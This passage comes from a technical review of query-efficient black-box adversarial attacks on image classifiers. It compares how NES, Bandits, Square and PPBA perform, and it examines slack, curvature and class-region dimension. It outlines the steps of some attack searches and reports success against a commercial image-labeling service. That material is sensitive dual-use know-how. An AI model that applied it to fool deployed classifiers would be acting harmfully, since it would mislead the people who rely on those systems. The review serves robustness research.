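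| Gradient changes slowly, sign descent | d³/δ⁴ | Quoted by Qiu and Tong | Linear in d |

The lower bounds for R and m follow from the ordinary one. A loss that depends on only m of the d inputs has a Hessian with at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so its effective rank is at most m. The class of losses with effective rank at most m then includes all the hard m-dimensional examples, so the worst-case number of queries for any method on this class grows at least linearly with m.

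If a gradient has only s nonzero entries, an attacker who already knows their positions still has to measure s values. Compressed-sensing theory raises this to s log(d/s) when the attacker fixes all the probes in advance and the method must also work when the other entries are small but not exactly zero. GraCe can use fewer probes than this because it chooses later probes based on earlier answers.

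### Sparsity in pixels and in frequency

Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in input gradients, but Cai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for ImageNet. They computed gradients at 100 random points, each within a random set of 1,000 dimensions, and sorted the entries by magnitude. Because the sorted values fell quickly, they call the gradients highly compressible. However, sorting alone produces some decline. Among 1,000 independent Gaussian values, the largest magnitude is about five times the median magnitude.

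Their formal definition is much stricter than the word "compressible" suggests. It requires the i-th largest entry to be at most i^(−1/p)‖g‖ for some p between 0 and 1. The squares of the remaining entries after the largest then sum to less than 0.645 of the squared length, however large d is. A single pixel value must therefore account for at least 35% of the gradient's squared length, and at least 92% when p = ½. *Fully Adaptive Zeroth-Order Method for Minimizing Functions with Compressible Gradients* (2025) notes that its bound implicitly needs p close to zero. Few image gradients can be that concentrated if neighboring pixels have similar derivatives.

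Every gradient satisfies the looser assumption of Qiu and Tong for some s, but s may be too large to help. If the derivatives are roughly Gaussian, the largest 10% in magnitude account for 44% of the gradient's squared length. For a 150,528-dimensional image, s is then about 15,000, which is ten times the number of random probes needed at a slack of 10.

ZORO saved no queries when Cai and colleagues used it to attack Inception-v3 on 100 images. Each step used 50 probes within a random set of 2,000 pixels and assumed ten large gradient entries. ZORO succeeded on 90% of images and needed 59 steps on average, or roughly 3,000 queries. Three competing attacks succeeded on 78% to 81% and needed 1,600 to 2,400 queries. The goal was to change few pixels, and ZORO did well at that, changing only 0.73% of them.

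Gradients might be sparse in some other basis. *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2021) proposes attacks that are sparse in a wavelet transform, including a variant that changes only the image's large wavelet coefficients. Li, Ji and colleagues assume in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* that a good perturbation is sparse in the cosine basis. They describe their attack, PPBA, in terms of compressed sensing, but it keeps only the lowest frequencies and never searches for the positions of the large coefficients. This reduces 150,528 dimensions to 1,500 for ResNet-50. PPBA therefore relies on low frequencies containing a useful share of the gradient.

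The search itself is a random walk over the retained coefficients:

1. Choose for each coefficient whether to raise it by a fixed amount, lower it by that amount or leave it alone.
2. Query the model, and keep the whole change only if the loss improves.
3. For each coefficient, record which of the three choices was part of an improvement.
4. Make the choices with the best record more likely in the next step.

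The table shows results on ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a cap of 2,000 queries. The last column includes failed attacks.

| Attack | Success | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 52.0% | 1,521 |
| NES in a random subspace | 50.7% | 1,511 |
| NES in the low-frequency subspace | 79.2% | 1,125 |
| Bandits with tiles | 74.7% | 970 |
| SimBA-DCT | 87.0% | 779 |
| PPBA with purely random choices | 82.9% | 790 |
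| PPBA | 84.8% | 668 |

The random subspace gave no benefit, as the linear model predicts, so PPBA's success depends on the choice of frequencies. Learning from earlier choices saved a further 15% of queries. On Google's commercial image-labeling service, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, PPBA removed the top three labels for 84% of 50 images and needed 314 queries on average when it succeeded.

Li, Ji and colleagues also ran a white-box attack inside the low-frequency subspace. It succeeded on every image, with an average perturbation length of 2.06 on ResNet-50, compared with 4.03 without the restriction. The shortest perturbation in a subspace can't be shorter than the shortest in the full space, so the unrestricted attack must have stopped far from the optimum. The experiment shows that the subspace contains adversarial perturbations, but it doesn't measure how much of the gradient lies there.

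### Curvature with respect to pixels

Most evidence for low effective rank concerns a network's weights. Yue and colleagues plot two Hessian spectra that fall off quickly, one for linear regression on MNIST and one for a three-layer network. Both Hessians describe how the loss changes with the weights while the images stay fixed. An attacker changes the image instead, which gives a different Hessian.

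For a ReLU network, part of the answer follows from algebra. The scores are linear in the pixels as long as no unit switches on or off. Within such a region, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where J contains the gradients of the scores and p the predicted probabilities. With C classes, the middle matrix has rank at most C − 1, so the effective rank is at most 999 for ImageNet and 9 for CIFAR-10. The margin between two scores has no curvature at all within a region. But an attack crosses many regions, and the jumps in the gradient between them don't appear in this Hessian. Strictly, the bounds don't apply to ReLU networks because they assume a Hessian at every point.

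Fawzi and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 decision boundaries have close to zero curvature in most directions, which suggests that the effective rank is low for pixels too. The finding doesn't determine the effective rank, because many small curvatures can add up. If one eigenvalue is 1 and the other 150,527 are 0.001, nearly all of them look like zero on a plot, yet the effective rank R is about 150.

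### The norm budget

If the effective rank is small, the descent inequality permits long steps, but it doesn't limit the total distance the image moves. A linear loss, for example, has no curvature, so the inequality permits steps of any size, and a single step along a random direction with nonzero slope could lower the loss by any amount. An attacker who must keep the image within a fixed distance of the original can't take arbitrarily long steps.

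On a nearly linear loss, T random-search steps give the same alignment as T pooled probes. For T much smaller than d, this is about

√(T/d)

The effective rank limits only the step size, which doesn't affect how well the perturbation aligns with the gradient. Shrinking the perturbation to fit the budget ε doesn't help either, because it shrinks the component along the gradient by the same factor as the rest. The attack still needs about d(r/ε)² probes, where d is the input dimension and r is the distance to the decision boundary.

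By the descent inequality, reaching the boundary takes about 2(R + 2)‖H‖r/‖g‖ steps if the gradient keeps its length. For example, if R = 12.5 and the curvature is strong enough that moving a distance r in the most curved direction can change the gradient by its whole length (‖H‖r/‖g‖ = 1), the inequality gives 29 steps. But after 29 steps in 150,528 dimensions, the alignment is only about 0.014, so the perturbation must be more than 70 times as long as the boundary distance. With a slack of 10, the budget is about 1,500 probes.

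In the worst case, where R = d, the same formula gives about 301,000 steps, and curvature determines that number. Once R falls below about 750, the number of steps depends instead on the slack and on what the attacker knows about the gradient's direction, so a further fall in R to 12 would not reduce it. Low effective rank can therefore explain why curvature doesn't make random search impractical, but it can't explain any reduction beyond that point.

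A hidden subspace has the same limitation. If the loss depends only on w·x for a single direction w, random search lowers it as quickly as in a one-dimensional problem. But the search also moves the input in directions orthogonal to w, which adds to the perturbation's norm without changing the loss. Only an attacker who already knew something about w could avoid this. Sparse gradients, by contrast, would help under a perturbation budget, because compressed sensing returns a vector closely aligned with the gradient.

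Fine-tuning a language model involves no such budget, which is one reason to be careful about applying its results to attacks. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains the success of zeroth-order fine-tuning by how an update changes the model's outputs. In its analysis, the estimated gradient is nearly perpendicular to the true one, but the accuracy of the change in outputs depends on the number of probes and the number of outputs, not the number of weights.

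They tested this on a LeNet with 29,624 weights, using a matrix that describes how training on one MNIST image changes the scores for another. With 125 random directions, the estimated matrix for an image of a 4 and one of a 9 had a relative error of about 0.34. A gradient estimated from that many directions has an alignment of only about √(125/29,624), or 0.065, with the true gradient. This hardly matters for fine-tuning, because the weights can move perpendicular to the gradient as long as the outputs remain acceptable. An attacker using a direction with the same alignment would need a perturbation budget about 15 times the distance to the decision boundary.

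## Experiments that separate the explanations

Most published attacks differ in several ways, so comparing their query counts rarely reveals why any one of them needs so few queries. A better test changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. The table lists what each explanation predicts for such a test. As before, ε is the perturbation budget, r is the distance to the decision boundary, and the subspace has m of the d input dimensions and contains a share s of the gradient's squared length.

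| Explanation | Change, with the rest held fixed | Predicted effect on queries |
|---|---|---|
| A weakly aligned direction is enough | Halve ε or double r | Four times as many |
| A small subspace contains much of the gradient | Search the subspace instead of all pixels | Fewer by a factor of ds/m, whatever ε is |
| Classifiers are most sensitive to low frequencies | Train the network to rely on high frequencies | Low-frequency searches lose their advantage, and random searches cost the same |
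| An attacker needs only the signs | Change ε | None, if the attack needs a fixed share of the signs |
| The loss is smooth and the boundary flat | Increase the curvature | More |
| The curvature has a low effective rank | Lower the rank further | Fewer until the slack sets the limit, then no change |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, because their effects multiply. In the formula k ≈ (m/s)(r/ε)², an attacker who knows something about the gradient lowers the first factor, and a large slack lowers the second.

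### What the bandit priors add

Bandits adds a time prior (the remembered gradient estimate) and a spatial prior (the tiles) to NES. In the Inception-v3 tests of Ilyas and colleagues, the two priors together cut the mean number of queries on images where NES succeeded from 1,735 to 703 under ℓ∞ and from 2,938 to 999 under ℓ2. These are reductions by factors of 2.5 and 2.9, although the paper's text gives the second as 5. Moon and colleagues repeated the ℓ∞ comparison with updated settings and found a factor of 2.8.

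NES without any prior already needs about 155 times fewer queries than one full gradient estimate. Most of the reduction from 268,204 queries to 703 therefore requires no advance knowledge of the gradient. On a nearly linear margin, NES also can't benefit from smooth patterns in the gradient, because its probes are equally likely to point in any direction, so low-frequency structure and shared subspaces can't explain the factor of 155.

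The factor of 155 can't be attributed to slack alone, because the full gradient is only a reference point and NES also depends on the boundary being flat in most directions. It also covers only the 77.8% of images on which NES succeeded, and these probably have more slack than the rest. Gradient structure can reduce queries by more than the factor of 2.5 found with tiles and memory, which are two simple priors. The Square attack averages 197 queries on the same architecture with the same budget.

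NES and Bandits differ in more than their priors. Under ℓ∞, NES makes 100 queries before each update to the image, whereas Bandits updates it after every two queries. Ilyas and colleagues tuned each attack separately and didn't test tiles without memory. When Moon and colleagues varied the settings of Bandits, its success rate and query count changed considerably.

On images where NES succeeded, the version with only the time prior needed 30% fewer queries than NES under ℓ∞, as given earlier. Averaged over all its own successes, it needed 1,781 queries, slightly more than NES. It failed on half as many images as NES, so its own average includes harder images.

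The savings were less consistent on other networks, for which Ilyas and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned on Inception-v3. On ResNet-50, NES used 2.4 times as many queries as Bandits under ℓ∞ and 1.8 times as many under ℓ2. On VGG16, the ratios were 2.3 and 1.02. The 1.02 comes from averages of 1,244 queries for NES and 1,219 for Bandits, yet Bandits averaged only 594 over all its successes on that network. Given the two methods' success rates, 1,219 and 594 can't both be averages over successes alone, so the 1,219 presumably includes failed attempts.

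Andriushchenko and colleagues also found a bug in the Bandits code, which selected test images without the normalization that the networks expect. Fixing it lowered the attack's failure rate on VGG16 under ℓ∞ from 8.4% to 2.0%. Choosing images at random affects results much less. Zheng and colleagues found that average query counts and success rates hardly varied across five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images.

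The Square attack variants compared in the section on signs provide a cleaner test because they use the same network, budget and search method. Spatial structure also accounted for only a small part of the reduction in queries there, compared with estimating a full gradient.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that squares work well because a square covers more positions of a convolutional filter than any other shape with the same area. They also attacked three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels. The Square attack averaged 48 to 86 queries on these networks, compared with 73 on an ordinary ResNet-50. The fit between squares and filters may therefore not matter much, though running the random-pixel version on the dilated networks as well would make the test firmer.

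### Adversarial training

As described in the section on smoothness, adversarial training makes the decision boundary flatter but moves it farther from the images. The flatter boundary should help an attacker, but the greater distance leaves less slack.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that adversarial training makes classifiers smoother, lowering their normalized curvature (curvature relative to gradient size) by a factor of more than 1,000. Penalizing large gradients during training had nearly the same effect.

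Adversarial training also makes gradients more regular in some respects. They contain relatively less high-frequency energy, as the section on frequency sensitivity described. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) find in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold, so they look more like natural images. There is less evidence that the gradients of different images become more alike. Gupta and colleagues found that these gradients shared fewer directions after adversarial training.

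Adversarially trained networks are much harder to attack, despite their smoother loss. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 4/255 and at most 1,000 queries per image for the Square attack. The attack's success rate was 79.04% on the standard network and 16.06% on the adversarially trained one. The failures include images that would need more queries and images that have no adversarial perturbation within the 4/255 limit.

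Moon and colleagues' results on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network help separate these two cases because they include a white-box attack. The perturbation limit was 8/255, and the black-box attacks could make up to 20,000 queries.

| Attack | Success | Mean queries, own successes | Median queries, own successes | Mean queries where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box projected gradient descent | 47.2% | – | – | – |
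| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 900 | 2,872 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 459 | 520 |
| Moon and colleagues' block search | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 247 |

Estimating a full gradient takes 3,073 queries for these images, only slightly more than NES's average of 2,872. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with a somewhat larger budget of 12/255, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly measured an average of 313 queries for NES, about a tenth of a full gradient. The gap that needs explaining thus almost disappears when the slack is small. Judging by the block search's success, about half of the images have an adversarial perturbation within the budget. NES failed to find one for almost 40% of those images, although 20,000 queries are enough to estimate six full gradients.

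The linear model predicts counts of this size. For a slack between 1 and 2, it gives 768 to 3,072 probes, or 1,536 to 6,144 queries at two per probe. It is less accurate on the increase in queries from the standard network to the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training roughly triples the boundary distance on CIFAR-10, and the budget is also smaller, so the model predicts about 25 times as many queries, but NES's average rose only ninefold. The averages leave out 37% of images on the standard network and 70.5% on the adversarially trained one, so the true increase may be much larger.

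The priors reduced the number of queries by a larger factor on the adversarially trained network. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits needed 5.5 times fewer queries than NES, and the block search needed 11.6 times fewer. On Inception-v3, the same factors were 2.8 and 4.4. This suggests that adversarial training gives an attacker more structure to use, yet the attacks needed more queries. A change in slack can explain this combination, whereas an increase in smoothness or structure would have reduced the number of queries.

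However, those two tests used different datasets and settings, and the learned search space of Liu and colleagues saved about as much on a standard bird classifier as on an adversarially trained one. This second result is a weak test of what happens when slack falls, because the adversarial training did little to protect the network. Without the learned space, HopSkipJump's median perturbation rose only from 2.64 to 2.95.

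*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) changed the gradients directly by training networks to have smooth input gradients with few extreme values. These networks were harder to attack, including with adversarial examples made for other networks. But gradients with fewer extreme values are probably also smaller, which moves the boundary farther away, so the experiment doesn't hold slack fixed. It does confirm that a network with smooth gradients can be hard to attack.

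### Varying the perturbation budget

Changing ε tests slack directly, because the network, the images and the gradient at each image stay the same. In the comparison from the section on signs, the Square attack's mean query count on ResNet-50 rose ninefold when ε fell from 0.05 to 4/255, close to the predicted tenfold. Failures hardly affect this result, since there were none at the larger budget and only 0.3% at the smaller. The median rose 19-fold, from 11 to 213, and on Inception-v3 it rose 16-fold. The medians may rise faster than the mean because the initial stripes alone fool the network on many images at the larger budget, so those attacks need almost no queries.

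Moon and colleagues tested NES on Inception-v3 at three budgets, with a cap of 10,000 queries. They retuned it for the two smaller ones.

| Budget ε | NES success | NES median queries, successes only | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80.3% | 900 | 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 74.8% | 1,200 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 48.2% | 3,000 | 99.5% |

These medians exclude failed attacks, so they cover different shares of the images. At ε = 0.05, 900 queries were enough for the attack to succeed on 40% of all images. At ε = 0.01, NES succeeded on 48.2% within the 10,000-query cap, so reaching 40% took fewer than 10,000 queries. The number of queries needed to reach 40% therefore rose by a factor of at most about 11, while the formula predicts 25.

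NES's step size probably explains part of the difference. With steps of 0.01 and 100 queries per step, NES needs at least five steps, or 500 queries, to move the full distance that a budget of 0.05 allows. It therefore can't take full advantage of a large slack, and its query count falls more slowly than the formula predicts as the budget grows.

The success rates show that NES also does worse than the linear model predicts on difficult images. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 queries should be enough whenever the slack is at least 7.3. If NES succeeded on exactly those images, 74.8% of images would have a boundary distance below 0.0041 and 80.3% would have one below 0.0068. The white-box attack shows that at least 99.5% have one below 0.01. Only 5.5% of images would then lie between 0.0041 and 0.0068, but at least 19% would lie between 0.0068 and 0.01. Such an uneven distribution is unlikely,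 so NES probably fails on some images where the linear model predicts success, perhaps because the boundary curves away.

*RobustBlack* shows that increasing the perturbation budget ε can help an attack more than adding queries. One attack it tests, TREMBA, searches a small space learned from other networks. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ε = 4/255, TREMBA succeeded on 5.24% of images with four times its usual number of queries. With the usual number of queries and four times the ε, it succeeded on 32.67%, and doubling the queries at that larger ε raised the rate to 37.79%. These results fit the formula, in which a fourfold increase in ε is equivalent to 16 times as many queries. However, a larger ε also makes more images vulnerable, and TREMBA's search space was learned from standard networks, so it may have been poorly suited to this target.

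Knowing the gradient's direction should matter most when slack is small. Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks that also use gradients from other networks kept high success rates even at very small budgets. These attacks start with a direction better aligned with the gradient than a random one, so they can succeed where the boundary is too far away for random probing.

### Targeted and untargeted goals

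Requiring an attack to produce one particular wrong class increases r without changing the network, the budget or the input dimension. For Inception-v3, the average ℓ2 distances given earlier were 0.36 for untargeted attacks and 0.84 for targeted ones, so under the linear model targeted attacks should need (0.84/0.36)² ≈ 5.4 times as many queries.

In Moon and colleagues' tests, NES averaged 1,660 queries for untargeted attacks and 16,284 for targeted ones, almost a tenfold increase. The query caps exaggerate the increase, because the untargeted attacks stopped at 10,000 queries and failed on 19.7% of images, while the targeted ones could use 100,000 and failed on only 0.3%. Counting each failure at its cap gives averages of 3,303 and 16,535, a factor of 5. The true factor may be smaller, because the untargeted failures might have needed far more than 10,000 queries. The agreement with 5.4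 is encouraging but partly luck, since the distances are measured in ℓ2 and the attacks used ℓ∞.

The Square attack's mean query count rose much more, about 23-fold, from 197 to 4,584. Slack alone can't explain this. The initial stripes often push an image into some wrong class, but they would rarely push it into a randomly chosen one. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a different loss for targeted attacks, because the usual margin worked poorly. They suspect that the strongest rival class keeps changing during the attack, so successive changes to the image cancel out.

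Bandits did better than NES at untargeted attacks but worse at targeted ones, where it needed 26,421 queries and succeeded 92.3% of the time, even after Moon and colleagues had tuned it for the task. The problem seems to be Bandits itself rather than a lack of structure in targeted gradients, because the block search also relies on neighboring pixels having similar derivatives, and it needed only 7,485 queries, less than half as many as NES. An attack can fail to exploit structure that is there, so a single ablation can't measure how much structure a gradient has.

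### Input resolution

The effect of input dimension depends on whether the network uses the additional pixels. Suppose that a network stays the same, but a new first step averages every 2 × 2 block of an image twice as wide and twice as high. The image then has four times as many inputs and no new content. The effects on an ℓ2 attack are as follows:

1. Each derivative becomes a quarter as large, and there are four times as many, so the gradient's length halves.
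2. The boundary distance r doubles, because the margin falls half as fast. The length of the enlarged image doubles too.
3. If the budget ε grows in proportion to the image's length, the slack stays the same.
4. Random probing needs four times as many queries, because d is four times as large.
5. An attacker who changes whole 2 × 2 blocks needs no more queries than before.

Under ℓ∞, r and the slack at a fixed ε stay the same. Random probing again needs four times as many queries. If the ℓ2 budget doesn't grow with the image, the slack halves and random probing needs 16 times as many queries.

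A network trained from scratch on larger images may behave differently. If its boundary distance follows the rule for random networks and the budget grows with the image's length, random probing needs the same number of queries at either resolution, as shown earlier. Testing both kinds of enlargement would therefore separate the effect of input dimension from that of slack.

Comparing existing networks is a poor substitute for that experiment because they differ in other ways that can easily hide the effect of input size. Inception-v3 has 1.8 times as many inputs as ResNet-50, and NES needed 1.2 times as many queries to attack it under ℓ∞. But NES also needed 1.8 times as many queries for ResNet-50 as for VGG16, although those two networks have the same number of inputs. Zheng and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and a vision transformer were generally harder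 to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The newer networks' decision regions also looked less fragmented in two-dimensional slices, which suggests that typical images lie farther from a boundary.

### Hidden gradients

A defense that changes only the returned scores leaves the boundary, the budget and the input dimension unchanged, so the slack stays the same. Any change in the attack's success must then come from what the attacker learns from its queries. Javeri and colleagues' gradient-confusion defense cut the success rate of the ℓ2 Square attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 87.76% to 4.15%. Large slack therefore isn't enough for an attack to succeed with few queries, because the attacker also needs scores that show which changes bring the image closer to the boundary.

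The same test shows that averaging only over successful attacks can be misleading. With the defense on, the mean for successful attacks fell from 466 queries to 21, because only the easiest images were still attacked successfully. If each failure is counted as 1,000 queries, the maximum allowed, the mean over all attacks rises from 532 to 959.

Training can also hide gradients by accident, as it did in the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network from the section on signs. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, the Square attack cut that network's accuracy to 0.6%, while white-box projected gradient descent cut it only to 57.6% with one random start and 12.7% with 100. The boundary was close to nearly every image, but the gradient often pointed the wrong way. A high query count for NES on such a network would therefore be weak evidence about slack.

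This problem probably doesn't affect the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The block search, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 48.0% of images, almost the same as the white-box attack's 47.2%. If the network were masking its gradients, the block search should have succeeded on many more images than the white-box attack.

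## What cheap attacks show about the geometry of networks

Attacks need few queries when the decision boundary is close to an image and nearly flat in most directions. Two further findings about the shape of decision regions seem hard to reconcile. A random subspace with about 1% of the input dimensions often contains an adversarial perturbation, which suggests that adversarial examples are a low-dimensional phenomenon. But measurements suggest that the region a network assigns to a class fills almost every available dimension.

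### Both findings in a half-space

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image x "cat" if w·x > b. The cat region is then a half-space with all d dimensions, but how easily an attacker can get a dog image labeled "cat" depends on a single direction, w. The attacker doesn't need to know w, because almost every subspace of moderate dimension contains a direction partly aligned with it. This is why even a random subspace can be viable in the sense of Dohmatob and colleagues.

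A quantity called the Gaussian width connects the two findings exactly. The Gaussian width of a set of directions is the largest inner product between a random Gaussian vector g and any member of the set, averaged over many draws of g. Its square serves as an effective dimension of the set, which is about d for the set of all directions and 0 for a single direction.

On a linear margin, the directions that succeed within the budget are those with a cosine of at least r/ε, so they form a cap on the sphere of all directions. Because g is usually almost perpendicular to the best direction, the squared width of the cap is about

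d(1 − (r/ε)²)

A theorem that Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988 implies that a random subspace will probably miss such a set if the subspace's dimension and the set's effective dimension add up to clearly less than d. If the set is a cap, the subspace will probably hit it once the sum clearly exceeds d. A random subspace therefore needs about d(r/ε)² dimensions to reach the cap, which is the earlier formula for the number of random probes. For d = 150,528 and a slack of 10, the successful directions have an effective dimension of about 149,000, so a random subspace of about 1,500 dimensions is enough to reach them.

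A set with many dimensions can still have a tiny volume. In this example, fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ directions succeed. An attacker would never find one by guessing, but measuring slopes makes the search practical.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the high dimension of class regions is the fundamental cause of adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of images that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

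{x in [0, 1]^d : p(c | x) > p₀}

The threshold p₀ is 0.9 in most of their experiments. They sample the set as follows:

1. Start from an image of pure noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of class c with respect to the pixels, and take a step along it.
3. Clip the pixel values back to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat until the probability of c exceeds the threshold, and keep the resulting image.

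From up to a million such images, they compute the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d. Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The participation ratio equals d, the number of input dimensions, if the images vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary along a single line. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images.

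Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. In their view, a network confidently assigns to each class a vast number of images that no person would put there. The region for any class then comes close to every image, so a small adversarial perturbation can move an image into it.

They tested this idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy here is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a set of strong attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. As robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 70%, the participation ratio fell to about 250, and the squared distance between the initial noise and the final sample rose from near zero to about 600. Most samples looked like noise, but some from the most robust networks were recognizable, including horses, dogs and deer, whose classes had participation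 ratios of 140, 133 and 80. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

### How the starting noise affects the measured dimension

Strictly speaking, every non-empty perceptual manifold has all d dimensions, in both robust and standard networks. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if one image passes the threshold, all sufficiently similar images pass it too. The same is true of human perception, since a cat with a trace of noise still looks like a cat. The participation ratio therefore describes how the sampled images are spread out, which depends on where the sampling starts.

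Pure noise has a participation ratio of d, but an estimate from N samples gives about d/(1 + d/N). For a million samples of pure noise, this is 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the values reported for the standard networks. Those networks reach high confidence after a very small change to the image, so the samples are still mostly the noise they started from. The measurement therefore provides little information about the shape of the class region.

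For the half-space, moving noise images along w until they reach the boundary removes their variation in that direction and leaves the other 3,071 eigenvalues equal. If clipping is ignored, the participation ratio is therefore 3,071 wherever the boundary lies.

If the sampling had started from natural images, equally small changes would have left the participation ratio close to that of the images themselves. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the sampling from natural images and reported the distances but not the dimensions. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely correlated with them across networks. This supports their result about distance but does not test their result about dimension.

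### What could explain the correlation with robustness

The distance to the class region could explain why robust networks have lower participation ratios, whereas starting from noise can't, since all the networks were sampled in the same way. In a robust network, the image has to change much more before the network classifies it with high confidence, and these changes overwrite the noise. Even modest changes lower the ratio sharply if they are concentrated in a few directions. Uniform noise at CIFAR-10 size has a total variance of 256. If the sampling adds a variance of 3 in each of ten directions, the total rises by only 12%, but the participation ratio falls from 3,072 to about 700. The ratio may therefore be an indirect measure of how much the image had to change.

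The confidence threshold adds to the difference. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks typically assign a probability of 60–70% to test images that they classify correctly, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. A 90% threshold therefore selects images that a robust network classifies more confidently than it typically classifies real photographs.

One network in the study reached 43% robust accuracy with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. So a network can become much more robust while the ratio for some classes stays near its maximum.

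Salvatore and colleagues also support a causal link with a toy model, in which the class region is an ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, four times the length of the longest perturbation that the 8/255 budget allows, so even in the toy model, high dimension alone doesn't bring the region close enough for an adversarial example.

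To show that dimension causes vulnerability, an experiment would have to lower the dimension while holding the boundary distance fixed. Adversarial training changes both, along with curvature. In the linear case, vulnerability depends on the boundary distance rather than the participation ratio. Two linear classifiers with boundaries 0.1 and 10 away from an image have the same ratio, but the second takes 10,000 times as many random probes to attack at the same budget.

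### Random affine cuts

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured class regions starting from real images. They drew a random affine subspace (a flat slice of input space) through a training image from outside the target class, then used the network's gradient to search the slice for an image of the target class. They repeated this with slices of many dimensions to find the dimension m at which the search reached a target-class probability of 50%. By Gordon's theorem, d − m estimates the effective dimension of the class region as seen from the starting image.

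For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any class. The search started from photographs, so noise can't have inflated this result. However, the search had no distance limit, and for a linear classifier, a single random direction reaches the other class if the attacker can go far enough. The result therefore shows that class regions extend in many directions, but not that they are close to the starting photographs.

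Fort and colleagues found the opposite relation between dimension and robustness. Among the many WideResNets they compared, those with higher-dimensional class regions were more accurate under random noise and under 15 common kinds of image corruption. The dimension also rose with more training data and wider networks, and fell when the training labels were random.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they define both dimension and robustness differently. Random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack. Still, if the boundary is nearly flat, a network that withstands more noise should also have a more distant boundary. In that case, the 2022 results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that higher dimension brings the boundary closer. Making random cuts through adversarially trained networks would test that rule better.

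The studies also disagree about natural images. Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of about 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, compared with about 10 in the later paper. They also report that 98 principal components explain 90% of the variance, which limits the ratio to 98/0.9², or 121. The figure of 260 must therefore come from a different calculation or an error.

### Rival accounts of adversarial examples

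Dimension alone doesn't determine the distance to the boundary, so something else must explain why the boundary is so close. The table lists four explanations and what each implies for a black-box attacker.

| Account | Why the boundary is close | Implication for queries |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Many small derivatives add up | Random probing takes about d(r/ε)² probes |
| Predictive but fragile features | The network relies on faint patterns that help it classify | Searching patterns shared between images or networks saves queries |
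| Boundary close to the data manifold | Training bends the boundary around the surface on which natural images lie | Searching along that surface is worse than searching at random |
| Excess ambient dimension | Training doesn't control the network's response in directions where the data don't vary | Random probing works, but other networks' gradients don't help |

The best evidence for near-linearity is how attack success depends on the dimension of the subspace. Godfrey and colleagues compared their measurements with several theories, including one from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019) that is based on how volume concentrates in high-dimensional spaces. They read this theory as predicting that success under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ depends on the perturbation budget but not on the subspace's dimension. In their experiments, success depended strongly on the dimension, in the way the linear model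 predicts. They don't consider the 2019 theory refuted, because it consists of inequalities that may be loose.

Salvatore and colleagues object that multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones, which they wouldn't if networks were truly linear. The curvature measurements described earlier also show that boundaries bend in the most sensitive directions. More basically, linearity doesn't determine r, since a linear classifier can have a distant boundary. The flatness proofs for random networks do predict a distance, but only for untrained networks.

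The feature account comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). In one experiment, the researchers perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then labeled the image with that class. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabeled images classified ordinary test images with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore contain information useful for classifying real images. *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics, contrasts this account with the possibility that adversarial examples come from innate brittleness, such as overfitting to a finite sample.

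One objection is that the perturbations may also contain ordinary features of the target class. A perturbation toward "plane" may make the image slightly bluer, for example, because planes usually appear against the sky, and the new network could learn from that. The account fits the success of attacks that use other networks' gradients, but it can't explain the low query counts of NES, which doesn't use shared patterns.

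### Boundaries close to the data manifold

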